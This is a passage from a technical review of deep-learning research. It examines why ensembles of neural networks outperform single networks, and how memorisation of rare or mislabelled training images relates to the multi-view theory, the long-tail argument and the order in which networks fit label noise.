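where $y$ contains the training labels, $K$ the similarities between training inputs, and $k(x)$ the similarities of $x$ to them. A model with finitely many features deviates from this prediction at random. Under mild conditions these deviations average to exactly zero, so an infinite ensemble makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model.

The ensemble and the single wider model are also close at finite size. Averaging ten models divides the variance of their deviations by ten, and giving one model ten times as many features has roughly the same effect. If the models are trained with a small penalty on large weights, the difference between the infinite ensemble and the infinitely wide model grows at most in proportion to the penalty.

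Under this theorem, the ensemble and the sum of Allen-Zhu and Li's kernel models should nearly tie, but the sum scored about three points higher in the table. Those models trained for 200 epochs on randomly altered images, so they may not have reached the exact, smallest fit that the theorem assumes. Still, in both results a kernel ensemble does no better than one large kernel model.

The theorem does not conflict with the multi-view account, because that account is about networks that learn their features. Dern and colleagues note that random-feature models cannot fully explain neural networks. They did find similar behaviour in small neural networks, where an ensemble predicted California house prices about as well as one larger network with the same total number of parameters. But there is little reason to expect housing data to contain several features that are each enough to give the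 right answer, as photographs of cars do.

### Another reason why joint training fails

The multi-view theory predicts that the sum of ten networks does no better than a single network, but it does not predict why the sum did 3.2 points worse for ResNet-28-2 on CIFAR-100. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation that does not involve features.

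For squared error, the loss of an ensemble equals the average loss of its members minus the spread of their outputs around the ensemble's output. Joint training minimises this difference, so it rewards spread as well as accuracy. Suppose the target is 1 and two members output 3 and −1. Each has a squared error of 4, but their average is right. The joint loss does not penalise such offsetting errors. On new inputs the errors no longer cancel reliably, and test accuracy falls. Jeffares and colleagues call this "learner collusion" and extend the decomposition to other losses, including cross-entropy.

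On ImageNet, five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.10% accuracy when trained separately and 62.74% when trained jointly. Joint training was worse for all eight designs compared, by 4 to 14 percentage points.

Both mechanisms could be at work, with the multi-view theory explaining why joint training does not reproduce the ensemble's gain and collusion explaining the additional loss. The widest networks on CIFAR-100 did not show this additional loss. The sum of four ResNet-28-10 networks scored 0.3 points more than a single one, close to the tie that the theory predicts. But collusion alone could explain why joint training failed in most of the other cases, so that failure is weaker support for the multi-view account than it first appears.

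### Data without several sufficient features

A more traditional explanation is that ensembles average out random variation between networks, caused by factors such as label noise or training that gets stuck at different points. If this were the whole explanation, ensembles should help on almost any data. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore repeated the comparison on artificial data with no multi-view structure.

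The inputs were Gaussian vectors or mixtures of Gaussians, and a small hidden network assigned each to one of ten classes. The researchers varied the type of hidden network, added 10% wrong labels in half of the settings, and adjusted the dimension to keep single-network accuracy around 60% to 80%. Ensembles of ten networks rarely improved accuracy. In one setting with wrong labels, the best single network scored 74.3% and the best ensemble 74.1%. In one without them, the scores were 92.1% and 91.7%.

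However, this test compares the ensemble with the best of the ten networks, not with their average. The accuracies of single networks had a standard deviation of about 0.5 to 1 point, and the best of ten is typically 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. An ensemble that ties with the best network is therefore about 0.8 to 1.5 points better than a typical network. This choice of baseline would matter much less on CIFAR-100, where ResNet-28-2 had a standard deviation of only 0.23 points.

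Even with this correction, the gain on Gaussian data is much smaller than on CIFAR-100. The gain therefore depends on the structure of the data, but the relevant structure may not be several sufficient features per class, since photographs differ from Gaussian vectors in many other ways.

### Splitting the channels

The channel-splitting experiment tests more directly whether images contain several sufficient features. The intermediate layers of a ResNet produce channels, each of which responds to some pattern across the image. Allen-Zhu and Li froze the lower layers of a trained network and trained new upper layers using only a fraction of the lower layers' channels as input.

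In one version, a ResNet-28-4 had 128 channels at the point of the split, and each of eight new networks received a different 16 of them. Average individual accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 78.53% to 74.93%, but ensemble accuracy fell only from 81.84% to 81.74%. The multi-view explanation is that, for most images, an eighth of the channels still contains a feature sufficient for classification, and the eight networks together cover the features that each one lacks.

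The result was less clear when the researchers averaged the channels in groups of eight instead of splitting them. Each network still received 16 inputs, and single networks did about as well, at 75.17%, but the ensemble's accuracy fell to 79.14%. In a narrower network, ResNet-28-2, averaging lowered the ensemble's accuracy by almost seven points, from 79.63% to 72.90%. Ensembles therefore recover the lost accuracy when their members receive different channels, but not when the channels have been averaged together.

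Splitting could work well for a simpler reason if many channels carry noisy copies of the same feature. A network with only 16 of these channels would detect the feature less reliably, and an ensemble of eight such networks would average out the noise and recover most of the accuracy. Test accuracy does not show whether the networks detect eight different features or eight noisy copies of one.

Allen-Zhu and Li also present heatmaps showing that ten ResNet-34 networks recognise the same cars by different parts of the image. These heatmaps are the most direct evidence that networks learn different features, but they cover only a few examples. *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) points out that Allen-Zhu and Li do not discuss how to estimate which views a given network uses for a given image.

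### Whether one larger network is enough

If a single larger network could match an ensemble, the ensemble's gain might come more from size than from different features. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one network of the same depth and four times the width. On CIFAR-10, both had a Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) of about 0.084. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the same way, both scored about 0.210.

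The ensemble and the wide network also improved on the same images. Their gains over a single ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.81 across the CIFAR-10 test images and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. Part of this correlation is automatic, because both gains are measured against the same network and both models have more room to improve on images that network got badly wrong. But the correlation was as high as expected between two ensembles of equal quality, so the wide network seems to correct many of the same errors as the ensemble.

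Allen-Zhu and Li's own experiments produced a similar result. A single ResNet-28-10 scored 81.51% on CIFAR-100, slightly more than the ensemble of ten ResNet-28-2 networks. The ResNet-28-10 is five times as wide as a ResNet-28-2, so it has about 25 times as many parameters, while the ensemble has ten times as many.

The benefit of widening conflicts with Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, in which a network misses about half of the features however many filters it has, within a wide range. In the two-layer model, a wider network is also no different from a sum of separate ones, because both just have more filters. In the real experiments, however, summing ten ResNet-28-2 networks lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, while making one of them five times as wide raised it by 5.1.

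These results are compatible with the broader claim that a single network misses some features. A wider network may miss fewer of them, which would explain why it improves on the same images as an ensemble. It apparently still misses some, since an ensemble of ResNet-28-10 networks gained another 3.2 points. That gain removed 17% of the errors, only slightly less than the 20% for ResNet-28-2. Abe and colleagues did not measure which features their networks used, so their comparison does not test this explanation.

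Ensembling can also lower the loss further than enlarging a single model. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens of web text and tuned the penalty on large weights for each model size. They used models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters to estimate that a single model's loss would approach 3.43 as its size grew without limit. For ensembles of 300-million-parameter models, they estimated that the loss would approach 3.34 as the number of models grew, and an ensemble of three already had a loss below 3.43.

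These limits are extrapolations, but the gap between them is several times the variation between random seeds, which was at most 0.02. Distillation worked here too, with a single 300-million-parameter model keeping 83% of the gain from an ensemble of eight. Kim and colleagues cite the multi-view theory as a possible reason ensembles do better, but did not test it. Limited data was the main obstacle in their experiments, which may be why increasing model size alone was not enough.

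### Different features or different predictions

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested whether making an ensemble's members more different improves it, as one might expect if ensembles work because their members learn different things. They used 574 ensembles and four methods that reward or penalise disagreement between members during training. Encouraging disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Of 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and did not significantly change another 29%.

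On ImageNet, three ResNet-18 networks reached 71.49% accuracy with ordinary training. Encouraging the networks to disagree lowered this to 71.10%, and stronger encouragement lowered it to 70.16%. Mildly discouraging disagreement made almost no difference (71.37%).

Abe and colleagues explain this by the large share of images that big networks already classify correctly and with confidence. If all members assign a probability of almost 100% to the right class, they can disagree more only if at least one lowers that probability. The methods cannot restrict the extra disagreement to images the ensemble would otherwise get wrong, so most of it affects images that were already classified correctly.

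These results are compatible with the multi-view account, because networks can learn different features and still make the same predictions. A network that relies on wheels and one that relies on headlights both classify most photographs of cars correctly. Their predictions differ only on the few photographs that show just one of these features. Forcing their predictions to differ on the rest would reduce accuracy without making either network learn anything new. Methods that encourage differences in the features would be a more relevant test, but the study deliberately left them out.

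It is harder to predict from the theory how often networks should disagree. In *When are ensembles really effective?*, Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023) compare the rate at which two networks disagree with the networks' average error rate, taking the ratio of the first to the second. They prove that the share of errors a majority vote removes cannot exceed this ratio, provided the ensemble meets a mild condition that held in all their tests. With ten classes, the share is also at least 1.8 times the ratio, minus 2.6.

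In the idealised multi-view model with two equally likely features per class, a network gets half of the single-view images wrong. For two independent networks, exactly one is right on half of these images, and both are wrong on a quarter, where their answers may or may not differ. They therefore disagree on between half and three quarters of the images, which puts the ratio of disagreement to error between 1 and 1.5. Theisen and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks of various widths on CIFAR-10 and found ratios below 1 only among networks that fitted their training set perfectly. Ensembling helped these networks much less than the others.

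A ratio below one means that the networks make many of the same mistakes, and the ensemble results also suggest this. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, an ensemble removes more than 99% of a single network's errors, while the ten ResNet-28-2 networks removed only 20% on CIFAR-100. Most errors in real networks therefore do not come from one network missing features that most of the others learn. Some images may be ambiguous, and some may depend on features so rare that hardly any network learns them. The multi-view account may explain the errors that ensembling removes, but it leaves most errors unexplained.

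### How networks fit the remaining training images

The experiments so far address whether separately trained networks learn different features. The multi-view account also claims that a network uses input noise to fit the training images that its learned features do not cover, but none of the experiments measures this. A training accuracy of 100% shows that the network fits these images, but not whether it uses noise to do so.

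The same results could occur without memorisation. A network that relies on headlights might fit its side-on cars by learning a roof shape that a few dozen training photographs share, instead of memorising speckle. It would then be learning signal, although from a rare feature. An ensemble could still beat its members, distillation could still transfer most of the gain, and splitting the channels could still hurt single networks more than the ensemble.

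Kim and colleagues found that the best settings for a single language model were not the best for members of a large ensemble. Members that trained for more epochs with a weaker penalty on large weights overfitted more, yet they lowered the estimated limit for the ensemble from 3.34 to 3.27. Kim and colleagues suggest that overfitting might help the members learn different views of the data. Another possibility is that each member memorises more, in a way that depends on its random seed, and that averaging cancels much of the harm. Telling these explanations apart would require finding out what a network's output on individual training examples depends on.

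## Which images are memorised, and whether memorising them helps

The multi-view account predicts that a network will memorise the images with few features. A multi-view image contains every feature of its class, so the network should classify it correctly whichever feature it has learned, without memorising it. The account also predicts that memorising the images with few features will not improve test accuracy, because input noise does not recur in new images. Experiments give mixed results on the first prediction and mostly contradict the second, though much depends on how researchers define a feature and measure memorisation.

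### Counting features across 20 networks

Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2024) tested the first prediction on CIFAR-10 in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*. They trained 20 ResNet-18 networks with different random seeds, each on a random 45,000 of the 50,000 training images, without data augmentation. The networks averaged 84.5% test accuracy.

Jiang and colleagues then looked for features in the last layer before the output, where a network represents each image as a list of activations. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these lists vary most. The top 50 directions were enough to keep a network's full accuracy, so the researchers treated each one as a feature.

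To match features between networks, they compared how the features respond to the test images. Let $v_{i,a}(x)$ be the value of feature $a$ of network $i$ on image $x$, with mean $\mu_{i,a}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{i,a}$. The correlation between this feature and feature $b$ of network $j$ is

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(v_{i,a}(x)-\mu_{i,a})(v_{j,b}(x)-\mu_{j,b})\big]}{\sigma_{i,a}\,\sigma_{j,b}}.$$

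Two features count as the same if the size of their correlation is above the 90th percentile of all correlations. Merging such features reduced the 20 networks' 1,000 features to 680. An image contains a feature if the feature's value on that image, divided by the feature's largest value, is in the top 10% of all such values.

The result is a three-dimensional table of zeros and ones, the interaction tensor $\Omega$. The entry $\Omega_{mnt}$ is 1 if network $m$ has learned feature $t$ and image $n$ contains it. Summing the entries along different dimensions gives how many features an image has, how many images share a feature, and how many networks have learned it.

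The networks were more often correct on images with fewer features. Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023) called this a direct contrast to the multi-view model in the first version of their paper. The images with the fewest features were standard views of their class, while those with the most showed unusual objects or rare viewpoints. The pattern was similar for networks trained on only 10,000 images and for photographs of house numbers.

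### What the count measures

The result changed little when Jiang and colleagues varied the matching threshold or used 30 components per network instead of 50, but it did depend on the layer. In the early layers, features did not distinguish the images that most networks classify correctly from the others. The difference appeared only in deeper layers, where the representations of easy images become more compressed and more alike. So the feature count probably depends as much on how the network processes an image as on what the image contains. If wheels, headlights and windows all activate the same "car" direction in the last layer, a photograph showing all three may count as having one feature.

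The counting rule may also produce part of the result by itself. With 50 features per network and a cut-off at the top 10%, an average image activates five features in each network. A typical car that activates the same five shared features in all 20 networks is counted as having five features, while an odd-looking car that activates five different features in each network is counted as having 100. The count therefore rises when networks respond differently to an image, and those images are probably the ones that many networks get wrong.

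These features also differ from those in the multi-view theory, where each feature belongs to one class and is enough to identify it. The most common features in the experiment appeared in many classes, often all but one or two. Jiang and colleagues found no obvious visual pattern in the images that share a single feature, although images that share many features did look alike. The experiment thus shows that the multi-view model does not describe the last layer of a real network, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model describes the parts of a photograph.

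### Dominant and rare features

Jiang and colleagues propose a different model, in which an easy image contains a few dominant features and a hard image contains a larger number of rare ones. A network learns features in proportion to how often they occur. It classifies an image correctly if it has learned at least one of the image's features, and guesses otherwise.

Suppose a class has 20 dominant features and 180 rare ones, and a network has learned 7 of the dominant and 3 of the rare features. The chance that it knows none of the five features in an easy image is

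$$\binom{13}{5}\Big/\binom{20}{5} \approx 0.08.$$

For a hard image with ten rare features, the chance is $\binom{177}{10}/\binom{180}{10}$, or about 0.84. With two classes, a guess is right half the time. The network therefore classifies 96% of the easy images correctly and 58% of the hard ones, even though the hard ones have twice as many features.

In this model, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's account, one feature is enough to classify an image, and a network learns only some of the features. But here the images left without a learned feature are those whose features are rare in the training set, however many features they contain. The interaction tensor supports this part of the model, since features that occur in more images were also learned by more networks.

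The two-patch model leads to the same expectation. With a cubed activation and an SNR of 0.2, the network memorises noise before it learns a feature if fewer than about 125 of the examples it has not yet fitted contain that feature.

Jiang and colleagues also used their model to predict how often two networks agree. Merging classes should leave the gap between agreement and accuracy unchanged, while grouping the images by how blue they are could change it. The gap stayed at 0.04 to 0.05 after merging and ranged from 0.05 to 0.10 across the colour groups. However, the agreement rates within the colour groups had standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.15, so these results only weakly support the predictions.

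### Counting the parts that are enough

A second way to count features is to look for them in the image. Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano (2024), in *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?*, define a view as a set of pixels. A view is sufficient if the network's prediction stays the same when every other pixel takes its value from the average training image. It is minimal if removing any part of it changes the prediction.

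Their algorithm divides an image into 16 regions and removes the one that matters least to the prediction. It repeats this with ever smaller regions until it can remove nothing more, and what remains is the first view. It then takes that view out of the original image and searches the rest for another, stopping when the remaining pixels no longer give the same prediction. In one photograph of a cat, it found six views for a ResNet-101, including an eye with the stripes around it, an ear, and the stripes on the body.

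Across the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, accuracy rose with the number of views:

| Views found | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.8% | 80.8% | 86.5% | 90.5% | 93.7% |

Networks that used more views on average were also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across convolutional networks and transformers. The multi-view account predicts this relationship, but Jiang and colleagues found the opposite.

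The two results are compatible because one is about parts of the image and the other is about directions in the last layer. A typical cat image has many parts that are each enough to classify it, but all of them may activate the same few directions. An unusual cat image may have only one such part but activate different directions in each network. Kawano and colleagues' result is more relevant to the first prediction because the views they count are closer to the patches in Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem.

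However, the number of views may partly measure confidence, because a very confident network's prediction stays the same under more masking. A cat that fills the frame may also have more parts that are each enough for the prediction than a distant cat does, without having more kinds of feature. Kawano and colleagues see no direct relation between these views and Allen-Zhu and Li's, which are common to a whole class, although they did find similar eyes and ears when they analysed different cats separately.

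### A score for each training image

Both studies count features mainly in images that the networks did not train on. Whether a network has memorised a training image is a different question, and Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, answer it by leaving the image out. For a training set $S$ and an image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, the memorisation score is

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow S}\big[h(x_i)=y_i\big] - \Pr_{h \leftarrow S\setminus i}\big[h(x_i)=y_i\big].$$

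The first term is the share of networks $h$ that give the image its label after training on all of $S$, and the second is the share that do so after training on $S$ without that image.

Suppose 99% of networks classify a certain photograph of a car correctly after training on it, and 97% do so without having seen it. Its score is the difference, 0.02. For a car photographed from a rare angle, the shares might be 99% and 30%, which gives 0.69. For a car labelled "cat", they might be 99% and 1%, which gives 0.98.

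Computing the score directly for 50,000 images would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data and compared the networks trained with a given image to those trained without it. Of 4,000 networks trained on CIFAR-100, about 2,800 see any given image and 1,200 do not, so the same networks can be used to score every image.

The memorisation score is high when a network cannot work out an image's label from the rest of the data. Both mislabelled images and rare, correctly labelled ones can therefore score high. The score doesn't identify what the network has stored, which could be speckle, a rare feature or the whole image, so a high score is not the same as noise memorisation in the sense of the theorems.

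Because networks fit nearly all their training images, an image's score is roughly the error rate on it when it is left out of training. Images like those that most networks got wrong at test time in the earlier experiments would therefore have high scores if they were in the training set. In the idealised multi-view model with two equally likely features, half of the networks would classify a single-view image correctly without training on it, so its score would be about 0.5. A correctly labelled image with a score near 1 must depend on something that hardly any network learns from the other images, which fits the idea of rare features better than the multi-view model.

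High scores were common. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 training images, or 36%, scored above 0.25 with a ResNet-50. On ImageNet, about 32% scored at least 0.3. Images scoring near zero were typical of their class, while those near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. Networks with other architectures memorised similar sets of images, which suggests that which images are memorised depends more on the data than on the architecture.

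### Removing the memorised images

Removing memorised images from the training set lowers test accuracy, which suggests that memorising them helps. When Feldman and Zhang removed the 32% of ImageNet training images with memorisation scores of at least 0.3, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points when they removed the same number of random images.

This comparison is less decisive than it looks. Removing a third of the training set takes away whole groups of similar images, from which a network might have learned a shared feature without memorising each one. It also removes mislabelled images, which probably did more harm than good. We can learn little about the effect of either kind from the average loss.

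A more precise test is whether a single training image helps the network classify a single test image. The influence of a training image $x_i$ on a test image is defined like the memorisation score, except that accuracy is measured on the test image instead of on $x_i$. Feldman and Zhang selected pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points.

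| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

They then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training images in these pairs, which make up at most 2% of the training set. Average test accuracy over 100 runs fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. The removed images had therefore helped almost entirely on a few closely matching test images.

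When the researchers kept the features of a network trained on the full dataset and retrained only its last layer on random subsets, just 38 images had memorisation scores above 0.25. The network had already placed the memorised images close to others of their class before the last layer. It therefore mattered that Jiang and colleagues counted features on test images, because memorisation could have hidden the difference between easy and hard images in the training set.

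### Why storing one image can help

If the memorised images contain rare features as well as noise, memorising them can help on new data even though the noise itself is useless there, as in the theorems. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Feldman argued that many datasets have a long tail of rare cases made up of many small subgroups, and that a learner cannot do well on a subgroup without having seen a member of it.

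Suppose a training set has 10,000 images, and 1,000 subgroups each make up one in 10,000 of all images. About 37% of these subgroups will appear in the training set exactly once. Together they make up 3.7% of new images, so a network that stores the single examples could gain up to 3.7 percentage points of accuracy. But a single example from a real subgroup looks just like an outlier or a labelling error, so a network that stores all the useful examples will store some useless ones too.

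The two-patch model can show how storing one image might help with another. A gradient step adds the image's patches to the filters, including the one with the rare feature. With the ordinary ReLU, the rough calculation for Kou and colleagues' network applies here, except that only $k$ of the $n$ examples contain the feature. The feature determines the prediction on a new image if $k\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ exceeds the chance overlaps between noise vectors, which are about $\sqrt{n/d}$. With 1,000 examples in a million dimensions, a feature that appears in only one example can determine the prediction if its SNR is above about 0.18. Speckle that never recurs doesn't help with new images, however strong it is.

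With the powered activation, a feature seen only once would grow too slowly to be learned, because the noise vector is longer and grows faster. Allen-Zhu and Li's second prediction therefore depends on two simplifications, that the activation shrinks small responses and that every feature appears in many examples. The broader claim that networks learn common features and store the remaining images individually does not depend on either.

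If the long-tail argument is right, methods that suppress memorisation should reduce accuracy on long-tailed data most for rare subgroups. Feldman and Zhang note that earlier work had already observed this effect in differentially private training. In the proofs where such methods help, every example contains a shared signal, so suppressing memorisation loses nothing useful.

### Near-duplicates and a replication

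One objection is that the benefit of memorisation comes from flaws in the datasets. A NeurIPS reviewer of *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) pointed out that the highest influence scores belong to near-duplicates, and argued that a true outlier would be unlikely to have a match in the test set. If so, memorisation would help less on datasets without duplicates.

Feldman and Zhang agree that influences above 0.4 almost always come from near-duplicates or photographs taken together, especially in CIFAR-100. In such pairs, even the details of a particular photograph recur, so storing them helps for a reason unrelated to rare features. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs showed similar objects from different sets of photographs. If that share holds for CIFAR-100 alone, about 800 of its pairs have influences below 0.4, and each raises accuracy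 on one test image by at least 15 percentage points. Together they would still add roughly 1.2 points of test accuracy, about half of the measured benefit.

The argument about outliers is also too strong. A subgroup that makes up one in 50,000 images has an 18% chance of appearing in a test set of 10,000, and there may be thousands of such subgroups.

The same reviewer suggested measuring memorisation for sets of images, by leaving out all the members of a subgroup at once. This would address the score's failure to detect some memorised images. If two nearly identical photographs are both in the training set, a network trained on only one of them can often classify the other, so both may have low scores even if a network trained on both has stored them individually.

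Feldman and Zhang also discuss a 2017 result that seems to count against them. Arpit and colleagues found that regularisation can make it harder for a network to fit random labels while having little effect on its accuracy with true labels. Feldman and Zhang reply that the regularised networks still memorised a significant fraction of the random labels and fitted the true training data almost perfectly. The result therefore shows that a network can lose some of its capacity to memorise with little effect on accuracy, but it doesn't show that memorising is unnecessary.

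*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) repeated the test on text instead of images. It ranked the training examples of three language tasks by a related score, which estimates how strongly each example influences the network's prediction on that same example. Removing the most memorised examples lowered test performance markedly more than removing random ones. The benefit is therefore not limited to image datasets, though removing the examples also removes whatever they could have taught the network about shared features.

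### Memorising wrong labels

Wrong labels are the clearest case in which memorising does harm. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* measures how much of a network's output reflects them. Let $X$ be a randomly chosen training image, $Y$ its true class, $\tilde Y$ the label used in training, and $\hat Y$ the network's prediction. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the amount by which knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$. The information that the predictions carry about the images then splits exactly into three parts:

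$$I(X;\hat Y) = \underbrace{I(\hat Y;Y)}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{I(\hat Y;\tilde Y\mid Y)}_{\text{memorisation}} + \underbrace{I(\hat Y;X\mid Y,\tilde Y)}_{\text{heterogeneity}}.$$

The signal term measures how well the predictions reveal the true class. The memorisation term measures what the predictions reveal about the training label beyond the true class. The heterogeneity term covers differences between images with the same true class and training label. This last term disappears once the network reproduces every label with certainty, so it cannot be used to identify correctly labelled images that a network has memorised.

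The experiments used a multilayer perceptron, a network without convolutions, with 669,706 parameters. It trained for 200 epochs on the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST, with a share of the labels changed to random wrong classes. The table shows averages over ten runs, with the terms divided by $\ln 10$, the largest possible value with ten classes. The last column gives the memorisation term of a network that reproduces every wrong label.

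| Wrong labels | Best test accuracy | Final test accuracy | Signal | Memorisation | Full memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.3% | 85.5% | 0.592 | 0.388 | 0.408 |
| 40% | 96.5% | 65.9% | 0.326 | 0.640 | 0.674 |
| 60% | 94.8% | 43.0% | 0.136 | 0.809 | 0.865 |
| 80% | 86.3% | 20.0% | 0.020 | 0.893 | 0.980 |

The signal term dominated early in training, and the memorisation term grew later. By the end, the networks reproduced 96% to 98% of the wrong labels. The memorisation term stayed near zero on test images with freshly drawn wrong labels, because the networks had not been trained on those labels.

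The final test accuracies are close to the share of correct labels. A classifier that copied the label of the most similar training image would score about the same. This suggests that what the networks stored went beyond the details of single images and affected their predictions on similar new ones. Feldman and Zhang's pairs show the same effect with correct labels, where it raises accuracy instead of lowering it.

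As a measuring tool, the memorisation term added little to a simple count of reproduced wrong labels. The two had a median correlation of 0.993 over training, and the term was close to the lowest value that the training accuracies allow. Its main advantage is that it starts near zero, whereas the count starts higher because some predictions match wrong labels by chance. When every label was wrong, the count already included 12% of the labels after one epoch. Subtracting the expected number of chance matches from the count largely corrects this.

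The runs with every label wrong also showed that such labels carry some information, because each one rules out the class it names. The networks memorised 96% of these labels, but they also learned to avoid the correct class, so their test accuracy was 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. When labels were drawn at random from all ten classes, so that some were correct, test accuracy was 10.1%.

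## Evidence from training curves: which is fitted first

Allen-Zhu and Li's proof predicts that a network first learns shared features, then memorises the examples those features don't classify correctly. In a real dataset, nobody knows in advance which examples those will be. Most experiments therefore give some training images wrong labels, which a network can fit only by memorising, and record when the network fits them.

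### Patterns before noise

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, made the influential claim that networks learn simple patterns before they memorise. They gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted most of their training labels, then fell as they fitted the random ones. Over the same period, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 255 was enough to change the predicted class of a growing share of held-out images.

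The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) gives the usual explanation, which is that correctly labelled images of a class push the weights in similar directions, while mislabelled images push them in inconsistent directions that largely cancel out. The two-patch model has the same asymmetry, because every example contributes to the signal coefficient but only one contributes to each noise coefficient.

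Another of the 2017 experiments used correct labels, which makes it more relevant to the multi-view account. Arpit and colleagues trained a fully connected network for one epoch (one pass through the training data) from each of 100 random starts. The network classified many images correctly in nearly every run and many others incorrectly in nearly every run. When they replaced the images with random pixels, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce.

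Real data therefore contain easy images that networks fit early, as the multi-view account predicts. But the account also predicts that the images a network doesn't fit early depend on its random initialisation. Images that nearly every network gets wrong after one epoch, like those with memorisation scores near 1, are better explained by rare features.

### A theorem with two stages

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* proves a similar order for the two-patch model with the ordinary ReLU, when $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is of constant size and a constant share of the labels is wrong. Let $\gamma$ and $\rho_i$ be the signal and noise coefficients, averaged over the filters. The margins by which the network reproduces the training labels are then roughly

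$$z_{\text{correct}} \approx \rho_i + \gamma, \qquad z_{\text{wrong}} \approx \rho_i - \gamma,$$

because the signal supports a correct label and opposes a wrong one.

At the end of the first stage, $\gamma$ is larger than every $\rho_i$, so the network fits all the correct labels and none of the wrong ones. The second stage occurs because mislabelled examples then have more weight in the gradient. Suppose $\gamma$ is 2 and every $\rho_i$ is 1. A correctly labelled example has a margin of 3 and a weight of about 0.05, while a mislabelled one has a margin of −1 and a weight of 0.73. The noise coefficients of the mislabelled examples therefore grow about 15 times as fast as those of the correctly labelled ones. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the mislabelled examples also outweigh the correctly labelled ones in the update for $\gamma$, so $\gamma$ starts to shrink. By the time the training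 loss is close to zero, $\rho_i$ exceeds $\gamma$ for a constant share of the mislabelled examples, and the network reproduces their wrong labels.

The theorem supports two common remedies for wrong labels. The first is early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted all the training examples. At the end of the first stage, the test error is at most $e^{-d/(Cn)}$ for some constant $C$. The second is to identify mislabelled examples by their loss. At the end of the same stage, the loss is above $\log 2$ (about 0.69) for every mislabelled example and below it for every correctly labelled one.

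However, the two stages appear only if the signal is strong enough. Kou and colleagues' theorem covers small values of $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$. In its worked example, the signal coefficient was 0.1 and the noise coefficients were about 1, which gives margins of 1.1 for correct labels and 0.9 for wrong ones. Such a network fits correct and wrong labels at almost the same time, even though it learns the signal.

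Han, Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested their theorem on 100 planted examples in 2,000 dimensions, with a signal of length 20 and 10% wrong labels. They trained with full-batch gradient descent, which uses every example at each step. Accuracy on the wrong labels first dropped to zero, then rose as the noise coefficients of the mislabelled examples overtook the signal coefficient. With these settings $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is 20, so at the start the signal coefficient should grow about 16 times as fast as a typical noise coefficient. The experiment so confirms the theory in an easy case, far from the values at which the order of fitting might change.

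They also trained a VGG network on the aeroplanes and cars in CIFAR-10, with 20% of the labels flipped. Accuracy on the flipped labels again first fell and then rose to 100%. With only two classes, a fall in accuracy on the flipped labels means a rise in accuracy on the true ones, so this curve shows directly that the network first classified the mislabelled images by what they depict. SHAP, an attribution method, highlighted wings and car outlines at epochs 1 and 41, and scattered background regions at epochs 81 and 121. This is consistent with the network moving from shared features to details of single images, although such maps cover only a few images.

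### A case where wrong labels come first

Liu and Lu report the opposite order in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*. They trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113 with some wrong labels. In the first epochs of full-batch training, accuracy on the wrong labels rose slightly sooner than accuracy on the correct ones. This happened in small and large networks and with several optimisers, and the gap was wider when fewer labels were wrong.

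They explain it through the gradients. Let $G_c$ be the sum of the gradients from the $n_c$ correctly labelled examples, and $G_w$ the sum from the $n_w$ mislabelled ones. A small step along the total gradient reduces the loss per example at the rates

$$s_c = \frac{\langle G_c,\, G_c+G_w\rangle}{n_c}, \qquad s_w = \frac{\langle G_w,\, G_c+G_w\rangle}{n_w}.$$

Liu and Lu found that $G_c$ and $G_w$ partly oppose each other at the start, but both rates are positive. They argue that the rate $s_w$ can be larger because the mislabelled group is smaller, so each of its members gets a stronger push. Full-batch training repeats this push at every step. Small batches contain different wrong labels each time, which should weaken or remove the effect.

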